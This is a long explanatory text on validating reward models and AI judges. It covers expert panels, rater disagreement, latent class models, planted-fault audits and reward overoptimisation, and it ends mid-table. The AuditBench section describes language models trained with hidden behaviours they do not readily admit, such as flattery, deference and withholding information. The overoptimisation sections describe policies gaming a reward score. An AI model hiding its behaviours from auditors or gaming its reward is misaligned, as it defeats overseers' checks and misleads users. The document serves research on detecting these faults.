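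A panel can't fairly test a score that influenced its verdict. Medical researchers call this problem *incorporation bias*. If specialists see a new test's result before making a diagnosis, they may give it too much weight and make the test look more accurate than it is. The same weakness affected the earlier study in which annotators saw an AI judge's score and reasoning before giving their own verdict.

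Hiding a medical test result may deprive the specialists of information they need. Bertens and colleagues describe a compromise called staged unblinding, in which the panel decides once without the result and again with it. A reward score adds no information about the user, so the advice company can hide it from the experts with little loss. The company should also hide which answer came from the newest assistant. In *Taking a closer look* (2026), a trial of a medical app, the doctors on the panel had taken no part in the earlier work. They reviewed the cases in random order without knowing which patients were in the group using the app.

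Experts can also judge with hindsight. *Symptom checkers* (2026), a review of apps that suggest what to do about an illness, recommends a "delayed-type reference standard", in which doctors follow the patient for some time and then decide what would have been appropriate. The advice company could wait six months to see what happened to the restaurant. But a restaurant can succeed by luck, so its success would not show that investing all one's savings was a good idea. The panel should therefore record one verdict before it learns the outcome and another afterwards.

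Only 29 of the 81 studies in the 2013 review explained how their panels handled disagreement. The company should publish the vote on each case, the reasons on both sides, and the number of experts who said they could not tell. The vote matters because a reward model that contradicts a 5–0 verdict is probably wrong, while one that contradicts a 3–2 verdict matches the judgment of two experts.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

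The study by Jafari and colleagues shows how much experts can disagree even under a careful procedure. Four language models each answered 90 invented messages about mental health, and three psychiatrists scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the severity of possible harm. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on other examples. They then scored the responses independently, without knowing which model had written each one.

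The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which here estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between responses. The correlation ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (whether a response made its limitations clear) to 0.295 for active listening. By convention, values below 0.40 are poor.

Averaging the scores of several raters makes them more reliable. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of n raters has a reliability of

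n · r / (1 + (n − 1) · r).

For all factors together, r was 0.269, so the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.53. Reaching 0.75, which counts as excellent, would take nine psychiatrists, or 32 for boundaries. Another panel of the same size from the same population would then produce similar averages, but those averages might still not be a sensible standard.

The interviews help explain the low agreement on boundaries. One psychiatrist asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and accepted responses that suggested professional help and were not presented as therapy. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. The third emphasised that a chatbot has little information about a user's culture and circumstances, and wanted an explicit reminder that it was an AI and not a professional. The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2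 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that the first had given a 4. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging these two psychiatrists' scores would produce a standard that neither holds.

The experts disagreed strongly where mistakes could be most dangerous. Scores differed from the group's average by 0.598 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and by 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The researchers describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed subjects, although disagreement about hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD was 0.137 points (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256), so it is probably real but may be small.

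### Could a better procedure have produced agreement?

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have helped. They argue that the psychiatrists understood the task, and that prolonged discussion might have led them to conform instead of judging independently. They also question whether discussion could reveal a correct answer. As one psychiatrist put it, "There's no blood test for a good response."

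The study is too small to settle the matter. With only one psychiatrist for each outlook, we can't separate the effect of the outlook from that of the individual. All three trained in the United States. Each scored every response only once, so some of the disagreement may come from individual raters being inconsistent over time. They explained their reasoning after finishing the ratings, so their explanations may make habits sound more principled than they were.

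The rubric was new, and one part of the analysis is confusing. The researchers describe 5 as the best score on every factor, but later interpret high scores on the two harm factors as signs of greater harm. The third psychiatrist had the highest averages on both, 4.73 and 4.78, which the researchers take as evidence of consistent strictness. If 5 was best, however, that psychiatrist considered the responses safer than the other two psychiatrists did.

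A better rubric might also have separated disagreements about facts from disagreements about standards. All three psychiatrists could probably have agreed on the answers to "Does the response say that it comes from an AI?" and "Does it suggest professional help?" They would still have disagreed about whether suggesting professional help is enough when the response doesn't say it comes from an AI, but the researchers would have known what the dispute was about.

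Experts agree well on some questions. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis in which kappa for agreement between clinicians ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the condition. The five raters in the earlier experiment with planted biases also agreed well when they only had to judge to what extent a specific feature was present. Low agreement on one factor is therefore weak evidence of how well the same panel would agree on a more concrete question.

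### When one expert accepts several answers

The psychiatrists disagreed partly because they held different standards. A single expert may also consider more than one answer reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects the validation of language models used as judges. Developers usually ask several people to rate each item, combine the ratings into one "correct" label, and count how often the judge matches it. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" defensible still has to pick one.

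Suppose that 100 experts must say whether an answer is harmful, and 30 say yes. If everyone was certain, 30 experts consider "harmful" a reasonable description. But if 30% of those who said no would also have accepted yes, the number is

30 + 0.30 × 70 = 51.

If a company blocks any answer that at least half of its experts could reasonably call harmful, it should allow this answer in the first case and block it in the second. The votes are the same in both cases, so the company can't tell from them which case applies.

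The same problem can make a good judge look bad. If the experts answer no whenever they are in doubt, and a language model with the same views answers yes, the two will disagree on every doubtful answer. A model with worse views might match the experts more often because it also answers no when in doubt. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual methods could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected by their alternative.

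In the alternative method, raters mark every option they consider reasonable, and the developer compares how often people and the judge accept each option. This needn't be expensive, since Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items worked almost as well as collecting every acceptable option for every item. Developers can also avoid much of the problem by adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option.

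The main weakness of the experiments is that the original datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers had to simulate which other options people would have accepted, under a range of assumptions, so the size of the effect among real raters is uncertain. The method also doesn't resolve disputes between people who are each sure of their answer. For example, the first and third psychiatrists might each have marked only one option and still disagreed.

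### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

If a question has a right answer that nobody knows, a statistician can still estimate how accurate each expert is. The best-known method, published by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene in 1979, is a *latent class model*, which treats the right answer to each question as a hidden category. The calculation starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority verdict, and estimates each expert's error rates against it. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to the experts who appear more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

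A simple version can be solved by hand. Suppose that three experts answer yes-or-no questions, that each is equally accurate whether the truth is yes or no, and that their errors are independent. Two experts with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a · b + (1 − a) · (1 − b),

which rearranges to

2 · agreement − 1 = (2a − 1) · (2b − 1).

Say that experts 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, experts 1 and 3 on 70%, and experts 2 and 3 on 65%. The left-hand side is then 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Multiplying the two figures that involve expert 1 and dividing by the third gives

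(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64.

So 2a − 1 is 0.8, and expert 1 is right 90% of the time. The other two come out at 80% and 75%.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the three experts right only 10%, 20% and 25% of the time. Their rates of agreement would be the same. As with the reversed preferences discussed earlier, the statistician can't rule this out from the data and has to assume that the experts are usually right.

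Independence matters just as much. Suppose the experts' real accuracies are unchanged, but experts 1 and 2 learned the same mistake from the same course. They are now both wrong on 5% of items instead of 2%, which raises their agreement to 80%.

| | Independent errors | Experts 1 and 2 share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of 1 and 2 | 74% | 80% |
| Agreement of 1 and 3 | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement of 2 and 3 | 65% | 65% |
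| Estimated accuracy of 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Estimated accuracy of 2 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Estimated accuracy of 3 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The estimated accuracies are too high for the two experts who share the mistake and too low for the one who avoids it, which can change verdicts. Under the vote-weighting formula given earlier, ln(p / (1 − p)), the true accuracies give expert 1 a weight of 2.20 and the other two a combined weight of 2.49, so together they can outvote expert 1. The distorted estimates give expert 1 a weight of 2.89 against their 2.59, so expert 1 wins every disagreement.

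The three agreement rates can't reveal the problem, because three unknown accuracies can fit them exactly in both cases. A fourth expert would help, because four experts give six agreement rates for four unknown accuracies, and a pair that agrees more than the other rates predict would stand out. A mistake shared by all four would still go undetected. Panels of language models are especially prone to shared mistakes, as the title of Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, suggests.

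Hidden-truth models also treat every disagreement as somebody's error. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to reward learning. Its method gives each expert a number like the sensitivity k in the earlier formula and estimates it together with the reward. If an expert's estimated number is negative, the method reverses that expert's choices.

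This worked well in simulated robot tasks, where the researchers knew the true reward and had created the misleading experts themselves. The method depends on most of the experts being reliable. If applied to advice, it could ignore or reverse an expert's judgments just because that expert holds a minority view about what good advice is.

### What one judge's scores can reveal

A *simplex analysis* works out what we can learn from scores when nobody knows the judge's error rates. When only two scores are possible, they can still rank assistants correctly. Suppose a judge passes 70% of good answers and 40% of poor ones. An assistant whose answers are 60% good will pass 58% of the time, and one whose answers are 50% good will pass 55% of the time. These pass rates don't match the true shares of good answers, but they put the assistants in the right order. The order stays right for any judge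 who passes good answers more often than poor ones, provided the judge has the same error rates for both assistants.

With three possible scores, the ranking of the assistants can become uncertain. In this invented case, a judge scores two assistants' answers as 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good).

| | Scores of 1, 2 and 3 | Average if the judge is always right | Average if the judge marks a fifth of adequate answers as poor |
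|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 36%, 24%, 40% | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| Assistant B | 20%, 60%, 20% | 2.00 | 2.15 |

Assistant A is better if the judge is accurate. But if the judge is too harsh on adequate answers, correcting for this puts assistant B ahead, because B gives more adequate answers. A million more scores from the same judge would not show whether the judge is accurate or too harsh.

The name comes from geometry, where a triangle is one of a family of shapes called simplexes. Every possible mix of three scores is a point in a triangle. The judge's typical mixes for poor, adequate and good answers form the corners of a smaller triangle inside it, and an assistant's position relative to those corners indicates its true quality. Nobody knows where the corners are, and different guesses can reverse the ranking. Several judges with independent errors can usually locate them, but this requires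 the same independence assumption that failed for experts 1 and 2. A validator can at least try a range of plausible error rates and report whether the ranking stays the same.

### Letting the judges rate one another

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses no correct answers. It has language models judge one another against a written list of values, called a constitution. Two models answer a question, often from a Reddit forum, without being given the constitution. A third model, which is given it, picks the better answer or declares a tie. The researchers present each pair of answers in both orders and record a tie if the judge's preference reverses.

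The method then estimates how much each judge trusts each model, meaning how likely the judge is to find that model's answer the best. The final scores are a weighted average of these judgments, in which judgments from higher-scoring models count more. Equivalently, if each judge picks the model whose answer it finds best to be the next judge, a model's score is the share of time it spends as judge.

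Chang and colleagues assume that a model that follows the constitution more closely is also a better judge of other models. That is plausible for some values, but it can reinforce a shared taste. For example, if models A and B both flatter users and model C is candid, A and B might each give 45% of their trust to A, 45% to B and 10% to C, while C gives itself 60% and the others 20% each. C would score 27% if the judges counted equally, but it scores 20% with trust-weighting because the judges who dislike its answers have gained influence. These scores would be the same whether candour or flattery were closer to the constitution.

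In one test, the researchers gave five language models five personas each, such as an empathetic or a corporate one, and scored all 25 combinations for kindness. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model for 21%. The scores respond strongly to instructions about how to behave, which is encouraging, and also reflect some lasting differences between models. But they describe the consensus of these particular judges, and adding or removing models could change it.

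### Measuring a value or setting one

A panel measures something when its members are trying to find out a fact that doesn't depend on their decision, such as whether two medicines interact dangerously or whether a user will still welcome the advice after a week. Later evidence could prove the panel wrong. A panel sets a value when its verdict creates the standard, as when a panel convened by the US agency NOAA drew up rules in 1993 for surveys that put a price on environmental damage. Evidence can still inform such a decision. For instance, if explicit reminders that a chatbot is not a professional made people in distress close the conversation, that would count against requiring the reminders. But someone would still have to weigh those people's needs against those of others who trust chatbots too much.

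Jafari and colleagues make a similar point when they call averaging a policy choice. They recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they begin, keeping the ratings of different outlooks separate, and sending the most disputed cases to a person. If a system has one known purpose, such as a crisis line, its developers can give more weight to experts whose outlook suits it. These steps make the choice visible, but a developer training a single assistant must still decide how it will respond when experts disagree.

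The advice company can appoint a second panel under the same rules to find out which kind of question it is asking. In this hypothetical trial, two panels of five judge the same 50 disputed answers.

| Question | Answers on which both panels reach the same verdict |
|---|---|
| Does the answer omit a risk that could cost the user most of their savings? | 46 |
| Will the user still find it helpful after a week's thought? | 38 |
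| Is it too discouraging? | 29 |

The panels nearly always agree about missing risks. Both panels could be wrong, especially if all the financial experts had the same training, but whether a risk is missing has a correct answer, so the company can treat the majority verdict as a fallible measurement of it. The company can also use a hidden-truth model to weight the experts.

The question about a week's thought also has an answer, but the user can give it better than the panel can. The company should ask a sample of users after a week and check how often the panel predicted their answers correctly. If the panel does no better than the ordinary raters, its expertise is of little use for this part of the claim.

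The panels agree on whether an answer is too discouraging only about half the time, as often as they would by guessing at random. The experts may have understood "discouraging" differently, so the company should first define it and ask again. If the panels still disagree, adding experts will not uncover a hidden standard. The company has to choose a standard, publish it with the dissenting reasons, and say who made the decision. It can then test whether the reward model follows that standard, but a high score would be evidence that the model follows the company's policy on tone, not that it helps the user.

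## Trial runs on known objectives and checks after training

If paired edits and expert panels find nothing wrong with a company's reward model, the model may be sound, or the checks may have missed a fault. The company can find out how often the checks miss faults by running them on reward models whose faults it already knows.

### Planting a fault

One team trains some reward models with a planted fault and others without. For instance, it might relabel a tenth of the comparisons so that any answer recommending a particular bank wins. Another team, which doesn't know which models are faulty, applies the usual checks and records its findings. A rule fixed in advance determines whether a description matches the planted fault. The clean models are needed to measure false alarms, because an evaluator who reports a fault in every model will never miss one.

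Suppose the evaluators flag 16 of 20 faulty models and 6 of 20 clean ones, so they detect 80% of faults and raise false alarms on 30% of clean models. If one in ten of the company's real reward models has such a fault, out of 1,000 models they would flag 80 faulty ones and 270 clean ones. A flagged model would have a 23% chance of being faulty, and an unflagged one a 3% chance. These figures are rough, because with 20 faulty models the true detection rate could be from about 58% to 92%.

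### Simulated users

The robotics experiments with simulated users, described earlier, are a simple version of this test, because the experimenters know the user's true weights. Wilde and Alonso-Mora show that the usual measures of how well an algorithm has recovered those weights can mislead.

One common measure, *alignment*, is the cosine of the angle between the estimated weights w′ and the true weights w:

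alignment = (w′ · w) / (‖w′‖ ‖w‖).

The measure equals 1 when the two sets of weights are in the same proportion. In one example, the user cares equally about the length and jerkiness of a robot's path, with weights of (0.5, 0.5). Estimate A is (0.4, 0.6) and estimate B is (0.6, 0.4). For each estimate, the researchers calculate how much of the user's reward the robot loses by taking the path that is best under that estimate.

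| | Alignment | Reward lost, first destination | Reward lost, second destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate A | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Estimate B | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

Alignment can't be used to tell the two estimates apart because it doesn't measure what the robot does with them. A small change in the weights may leave the path unchanged or send the robot round the other side of an obstacle. Measuring the lost reward avoids this problem, but only for the destination tested. Estimate A looks better on the first trip but worse on the second.

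Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that unless alignment is exactly 1, the lost reward has no upper limit, and that near-perfect performance in one situation guarantees nothing in another. In simulations of three robot tasks, the average correlation between alignment and the share of the best possible reward was only 0.41 to 0.45. Performance in one situation predicted performance in another fairly well for a robot serving drinks (0.80), but poorly for the navigation and driving tasks (0.44 and 0.48). The researchers drew the estimates at random instead of learning them, so the correlations might differ for the closer estimates that a good algorithm would produce.

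They suggest testing in several situations, including some chosen to be difficult. The advice company should likewise judge a recovered objective by the answers it favours across many topics.

Another weakness of simulated users is that they usually choose the way the learning algorithm assumes. A simulated rater who follows the Bradley-Terry formula can't show what happens when real raters depart from it. The company should therefore plant errors in the raters too. For example, it could simulate a rater who always picks an answer at least twice as long as the other, and count how often its checks detect the bias.

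### Hidden behaviours in language models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial with 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it does not readily admit to. Some models flatter every user, some defer to users who are wrong, and some give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

The evaluator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It questioned each target, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. The agent investigated every target 16 times with each set of tools.

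It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine the target's internal calculations helped with some models but did worse than the best conversational tools. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had built the target, ranging from an average across tools of 51.3% for the easiest type of model to 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

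A tool can help an agent find one fault and hinder its search for another. In one condition, the agent could read transcripts from Petri, a program that holds long test conversations with a model. It recognised deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without the transcripts. But it recognised a model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 attempts, down from 60, because it relied on the transcripts and explored less. A company that offers advice and worries about its model agreeing with users might accept that loss, but could not see it in an overall success rate.

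The agent also sometimes failed when it had the evidence it needed. Summaries of one model's conversations plainly described its growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy. In two-thirds of the attempts where the basic version of the text-continuation tool was available, the agent never used it.

The scoring was generous, since an attempt could succeed even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. Someone who listed ten well-known faults of language models without talking to the target might sometimes succeed, so a validator should measure that baseline. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would have reported one in a model that had none.

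### Why success may not carry over

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into the model explicitly, and they note that such narrow training tends to change a small, recognisable part of a model's internal workings. A fault that arises by itself may be more diffuse and harder to put into words. For example, a guess is easier to match with "recommends a particular bank" than with "gives clarity slightly too much weight relative to accuracy".

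The evaluators also know that a fault has been planted, so they keep looking, whereas a company checking its own product has reasons to stop at the first clean result. People can plant only the faults they have imagined. And AuditBench uses conversational models, while the advice company has to examine a reward model that only returns a number.

A miss is therefore more informative than a success. If the company's checks overlook a crude planted preference for one bank, they can't be trusted to find a subtle one, whereas finding it shows only that they work on faults of that kind. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on many types of target because nobody knows which type future models will resemble. The company could include some natural faults by keeping old reward models that turned out to be flawed and testing the checks on those too.

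### What happens when training pushes on the score

Trial runs test the company's checks. Judging whether its actual reward model is a good training target means predicting how good the assistant will be after training, so it is a question of predictive validity. The company can't settle this by watching rollouts if nobody can tell a helpful answer from one that only looks helpful.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against each of them, and scored the results with the large model. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell, a decline called *overoptimisation*.

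The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the policy with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. For best-of-n, the divergence is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of the divergence, the true reward, counted from the starting policy, followed the curve

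true reward = d · (a − b · d).

Here a describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and b describes how fast the reward model becomes misleading. If a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = a/(2b) = 5. At d = 10 it is back to zero, so the optimised policy is no better than the original.

Those distances are far beyond what best-of-n can reach in practice. Gao and colleagues' largest test, with n = 60,000, had a d of only about 3.2, and reaching 5 would take roughly 200 billion answers per question. But a worse reward model brings the peak closer. With b = 0.25, the true reward peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself and can move it much further. The curve for reinforcement learning has a slightly different form, d · (a − b · ln d), and the same distance has a different effect than it does in best-of-n, so divergence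 is a poor way to compare the two methods.

Random error in the reward model would not produce a decline. Suppose its score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Picking answers with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, so when the score rises by 2 points, the true reward rises by 1 point on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

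The curve is useful for prediction. The researchers chose its form from tests with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the measure of true performance. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

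### How much optimisation the data can support

A newer study asks how far a developer can safely optimise with a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For a simplified setting in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, they prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed

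σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed divergence, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Setting K too low wastes information in the data, while setting it too high allows extra optimisation that can't help and may do harm. The best K therefore grows with the logarithm of M, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more divergence.

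In the experiments, the highest true reward grew roughly in line with the square root of ln M, which rises by only 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward models, but with either fit, more data brought steeply diminishing returns.

Both studies leave out the error that matters most to the advice company, a mistake that real raters may share. They took their labels from the objective they later used as the truth, adding at most random noise. Gao and colleagues name this gap between labels and what people intend as their main limitation, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. The company can therefore use these studies as a guide to the shape of its own curve, but not to where it will peak.

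### Which uses a benchmark score predicts

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark, to avoid training a policy with every candidate. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the correct answer from four, on questions about facts, maths, safety and other subjects. The researchers then checked what the scores predict.

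Reward model benchmark scores are a good predictor of performance in best-of-n sampling. Across 113 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers each model picked from 16 candidates. The scores gave only a rough signal for reinforcement learning. In tests with 17 reward models, they distinguished poor models from decent ones, but all the decent ones, with scores from 49.8 to 68.5, led to similarly good policies.

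Some high-scoring reward models did badly when used to train a policy. This happened mostly when the reward model and the policy came from different language model families, and to a lesser extent when their training questions differed. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model. They consider a good score necessary but not sufficient for successful reinforcement learning.

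One possible reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its ordinary answers than best-of-n does, and produce kinds of answers that the benchmark never included. The best-of-n formula gives a d of only about 1.4 for picking the best of 16 answers. The correlation of 0.87 also comes mainly from tasks with checkable solutions, such as maths and programming, so it is weaker evidence about advice.

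### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that looked the same but behaved differently. Both were language models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing an answer.

| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on three benchmarks | 74.7%, 88.5%, 65.1% | 74.1%, 87.9%, 65.2% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons | 59.0%, 36.7%, 62.4% | 40.0%, 20.1%, 36.9% |
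| Policy after training | Collapsed | Improved |

The researchers trained the same policy under the same conditions, once with Qwen3-14B providing the reward and once with RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. Average performance on tests of science, programming, instruction-following and general conversation kept improving with Qwen3-14B but fell sharply with RRM-32B.

They attribute the difference to the reasons behind a reward model's choices. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model compares a comforting reply with a clinical one. It can choose the comforting reply because that reply has bullet points. The choice counts as accurate, but a policy trained with this reward model may learn to write bullet points instead of learning to comfort people.

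Lai and colleagues then compared two scores as predictors of how well policies turned out. Plain accuracy correlated with the outcome at only 0.22 to 0.38, while a stricter score, which counts a choice only if the reasoning behind it is also sound, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

This contrast is less decisive than it looks. It appears to rest on seven reward models, and RRM-32B strongly influences it. Recalculating from the other six models' published scores gives 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. The stricter score still does better, but accuracy no longer looks useless. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, also wrote most of the reference reasons and judged whether other reasons matched them, so a sound but unusual reason could count as a fault. Written reasoning also may not reveal what caused a choice. The advice company's reward model gives no reasons, so paired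 edits are a better way to find out what it responds to.

### Rewards that can't train a new policy

A learned reward can also train one policy well and fail to train another. In many experiments, researchers learn the reward while training a policy, using people's comparisons of that policy's behavior. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the finished reward and used it to train a new policy from scratch. They call it a *relearning failure* when the new policy does badly although the original did well.

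One experiment used a simulated running robot, with preferences generated from a known reward. Giving the original policy more training between rounds of comparisons made it run better, but policies trained later on the learned reward function ran worse. This is probably because a skilled policy produces few examples of bad running. The reward function would then learn to distinguish good running from excellent running, but have little data for ranking the poor attempts a new policy makes early in training.

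The learned reward function failed in a different way in a small grid world with two rooms. The agent was supposed to stay in the inner room, and the original policy did, so the reward function had little training data from the outer room. It sometimes assigned high rewards there by accident, which led new policies to go there. Averaging five reward functions reduced these accidental rewards, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. The original policies performed about equally well with one reward function or five, so watching them would not have revealed the problem.

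These were simple environments, and the remedies may not work for language models, but the test is still worth copying. The advice company will probably replace its underlying language model within a year and may want to keep its reward model. Before switching, it should train at least two different starting models on the frozen reward and compare the results. A failure would show that the company can't assume the reward model will work with its next assistant. It would not prove that the reward model misjudges help, because Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch between model families can be enough to spoil training.

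### Choosing an outcome to predict

Each of these studies needed a measure of success. Gao et al. used a larger reward model, which is convenient but is itself a learned objective. Malik et al. and Lai et al. used mostly public tests, which often have correct answers but measure something other than helpfulness.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses an outcome closer to what users want. Its benchmark contains pairs of good answers of which only one meets a particular user's needs, and a language model judges the trained policies' answers against a list of those needs. The judge agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. But the researchers had written one answer in each pair to meet the user's needs and the other to ignore them, which makes the pairs easier to tell apart than the answers of two similar policies.

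Benchmark rankings of six reward models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the results of best-of-n sampling and 0.37 with those of reinforcement learning. These correlations were higher than those of two older benchmarks. However, with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach almost 0.9 to be statistically significant. Ma and colleagues note that they measured each model's accuracy precisely, on about a thousand pairs per subject, but more pairs can't make up for having so few models. The benchmark and the outcome also rely on the same lists of needs, so an error in a list would affect both and make the benchmark look more predictive than it is.

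In its written claim, the advice company already named users' considered judgments as its outcome. These judgments are slow to collect and imperfect, since users may enjoy flattery as much as raters do. They are still a better outcome than the raters' approval, provided the company never trains on them. In this invented trial, the company saves a copy of the assistant at several points during training. For each copy, 400 users compare its answers with the original assistant's.

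| Distance from the original (d) | Rise in average reward score | Informed users who prefer the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 58% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 61% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 52% |

The reward score keeps rising, but the users' preference peaks around the second or third version. The difference between 63% and 61% could easily be chance, but the fall to 52% is too large for that, and by then users no longer clearly prefer the new assistant to the old one. The company had said in advance that such a result would count against training on the score, so it should stop training early and limit its claim to that amount of training.

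The company should also not advertise the 63%, because the best of four noisy results tends to be partly luck. To estimate how much better the chosen version is, the company needs to test it on a fresh group of users.

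## Combining methods that err in different ways

The advice company's reward model did fairly well on raters' choices and in the training trial, but badly on the paired edits. Counting passes and failures won't resolve this conflict, because some of the tests may share an error. The company needs *triangulation*, which means testing one claim with several methods whose likely errors have different sources. The name comes from surveyors, who use distances they can measure to calculate one they can't measure directly.

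### Naming the errors in advance

Social scientists took up the idea in the 1950s. Denzin (2015), in *Triangulation*, lists four things to vary: the data (by time, place and person), the investigators, the theories and the methods. The company could vary all four and still learn little if every version relied on people approving of an answer they had just read, because the likely errors would stay the same.

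Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) make this requirement explicit for epidemiology in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*. They ask researchers to address the same question with at least two approaches whose main biases are unrelated, and to compare the results. Researchers should name those biases and, where possible, say in advance which way each would push the result. Ideally, some of the biases push in opposite directions, so that they can't explain why the results agree.

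One of their examples is whether breastfeeding makes children slimmer. Breastfed children in Britain have a lower body mass index on average, but richer and better-educated British mothers breastfeed more, and wealth could explain the difference. In the poorer countries that researchers compared with Britain, wealth was unrelated to breastfeeding or richer mothers breastfed less. The association between breastfeeding and body mass index disappeared there, as it should if wealth was responsible for it in Britain.

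A trial in Belarus randomly chose which of about 17,000 mothers to encourage to breastfeed. The encouragement changed how they fed their babies but not their children's body mass index at six or eleven. This trial had a different weakness, because the encouragement might also have led mothers to healthier habits in general. But that would have made the children slimmer, so it can't explain the lack of effect.

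Lawlor and colleagues added a *negative control*, a comparison in which any apparent effect must be an error. They used reports of pigeons getting into the house, which breastfeeding can't affect. In a British dataset, breastfeeding was associated with fewer such reports, and the association was about as large as the one between breastfeeding and less childhood obesity. Differences between families can therefore produce an association of that size. Studies of siblings were too small to help, but the other approaches all suggested that breastfeeding has no meaningful effect on later body mass index.

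Lawlor and colleagues don't count running several statistical methods on one dataset as triangulation, because the methods may all reproduce the same confounding. Very different designs can also share an error. To test whether a type of cholesterol causes heart disease, researchers might use a trial of statins, which lower it, and a study of people whose genes lower it. If the genes act on the same biological pathway as statins, and that pathway also affects other fats in the blood, both designs could wrongly attribute the effects of those fats to cholesterol. Genes that act on a different pathway would provide a better check.

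*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* (Treur, Lukas and colleagues, 2024) recommends writing down what each method should find if the claim is true and what it should find if it is false. The second prediction is harder to make, but without it a researcher can explain away almost any conflict between their results afterwards.

### What three passes are worth

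A simple calculation shows why shared errors matter so much. Suppose that a test passes a valid objective 90% of the time and an invalid one 30% of the time, and that the company starts with even odds that its objective is valid. After one pass, the probability that it is valid is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

After passes on three tests with independent errors, it is

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.3³) = 0.729 / 0.756 ≈ 0.96.

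If the three tests share one source of error completely, they always give the same verdict, so the second and third passes add no evidence and the probability stays at 75%.

Real tests usually fall somewhere in between. In a simple model, the tests act as a single test some of the time and independently the rest of the time.

| How often the three tests act as one | Probability that the objective is valid after three passes |
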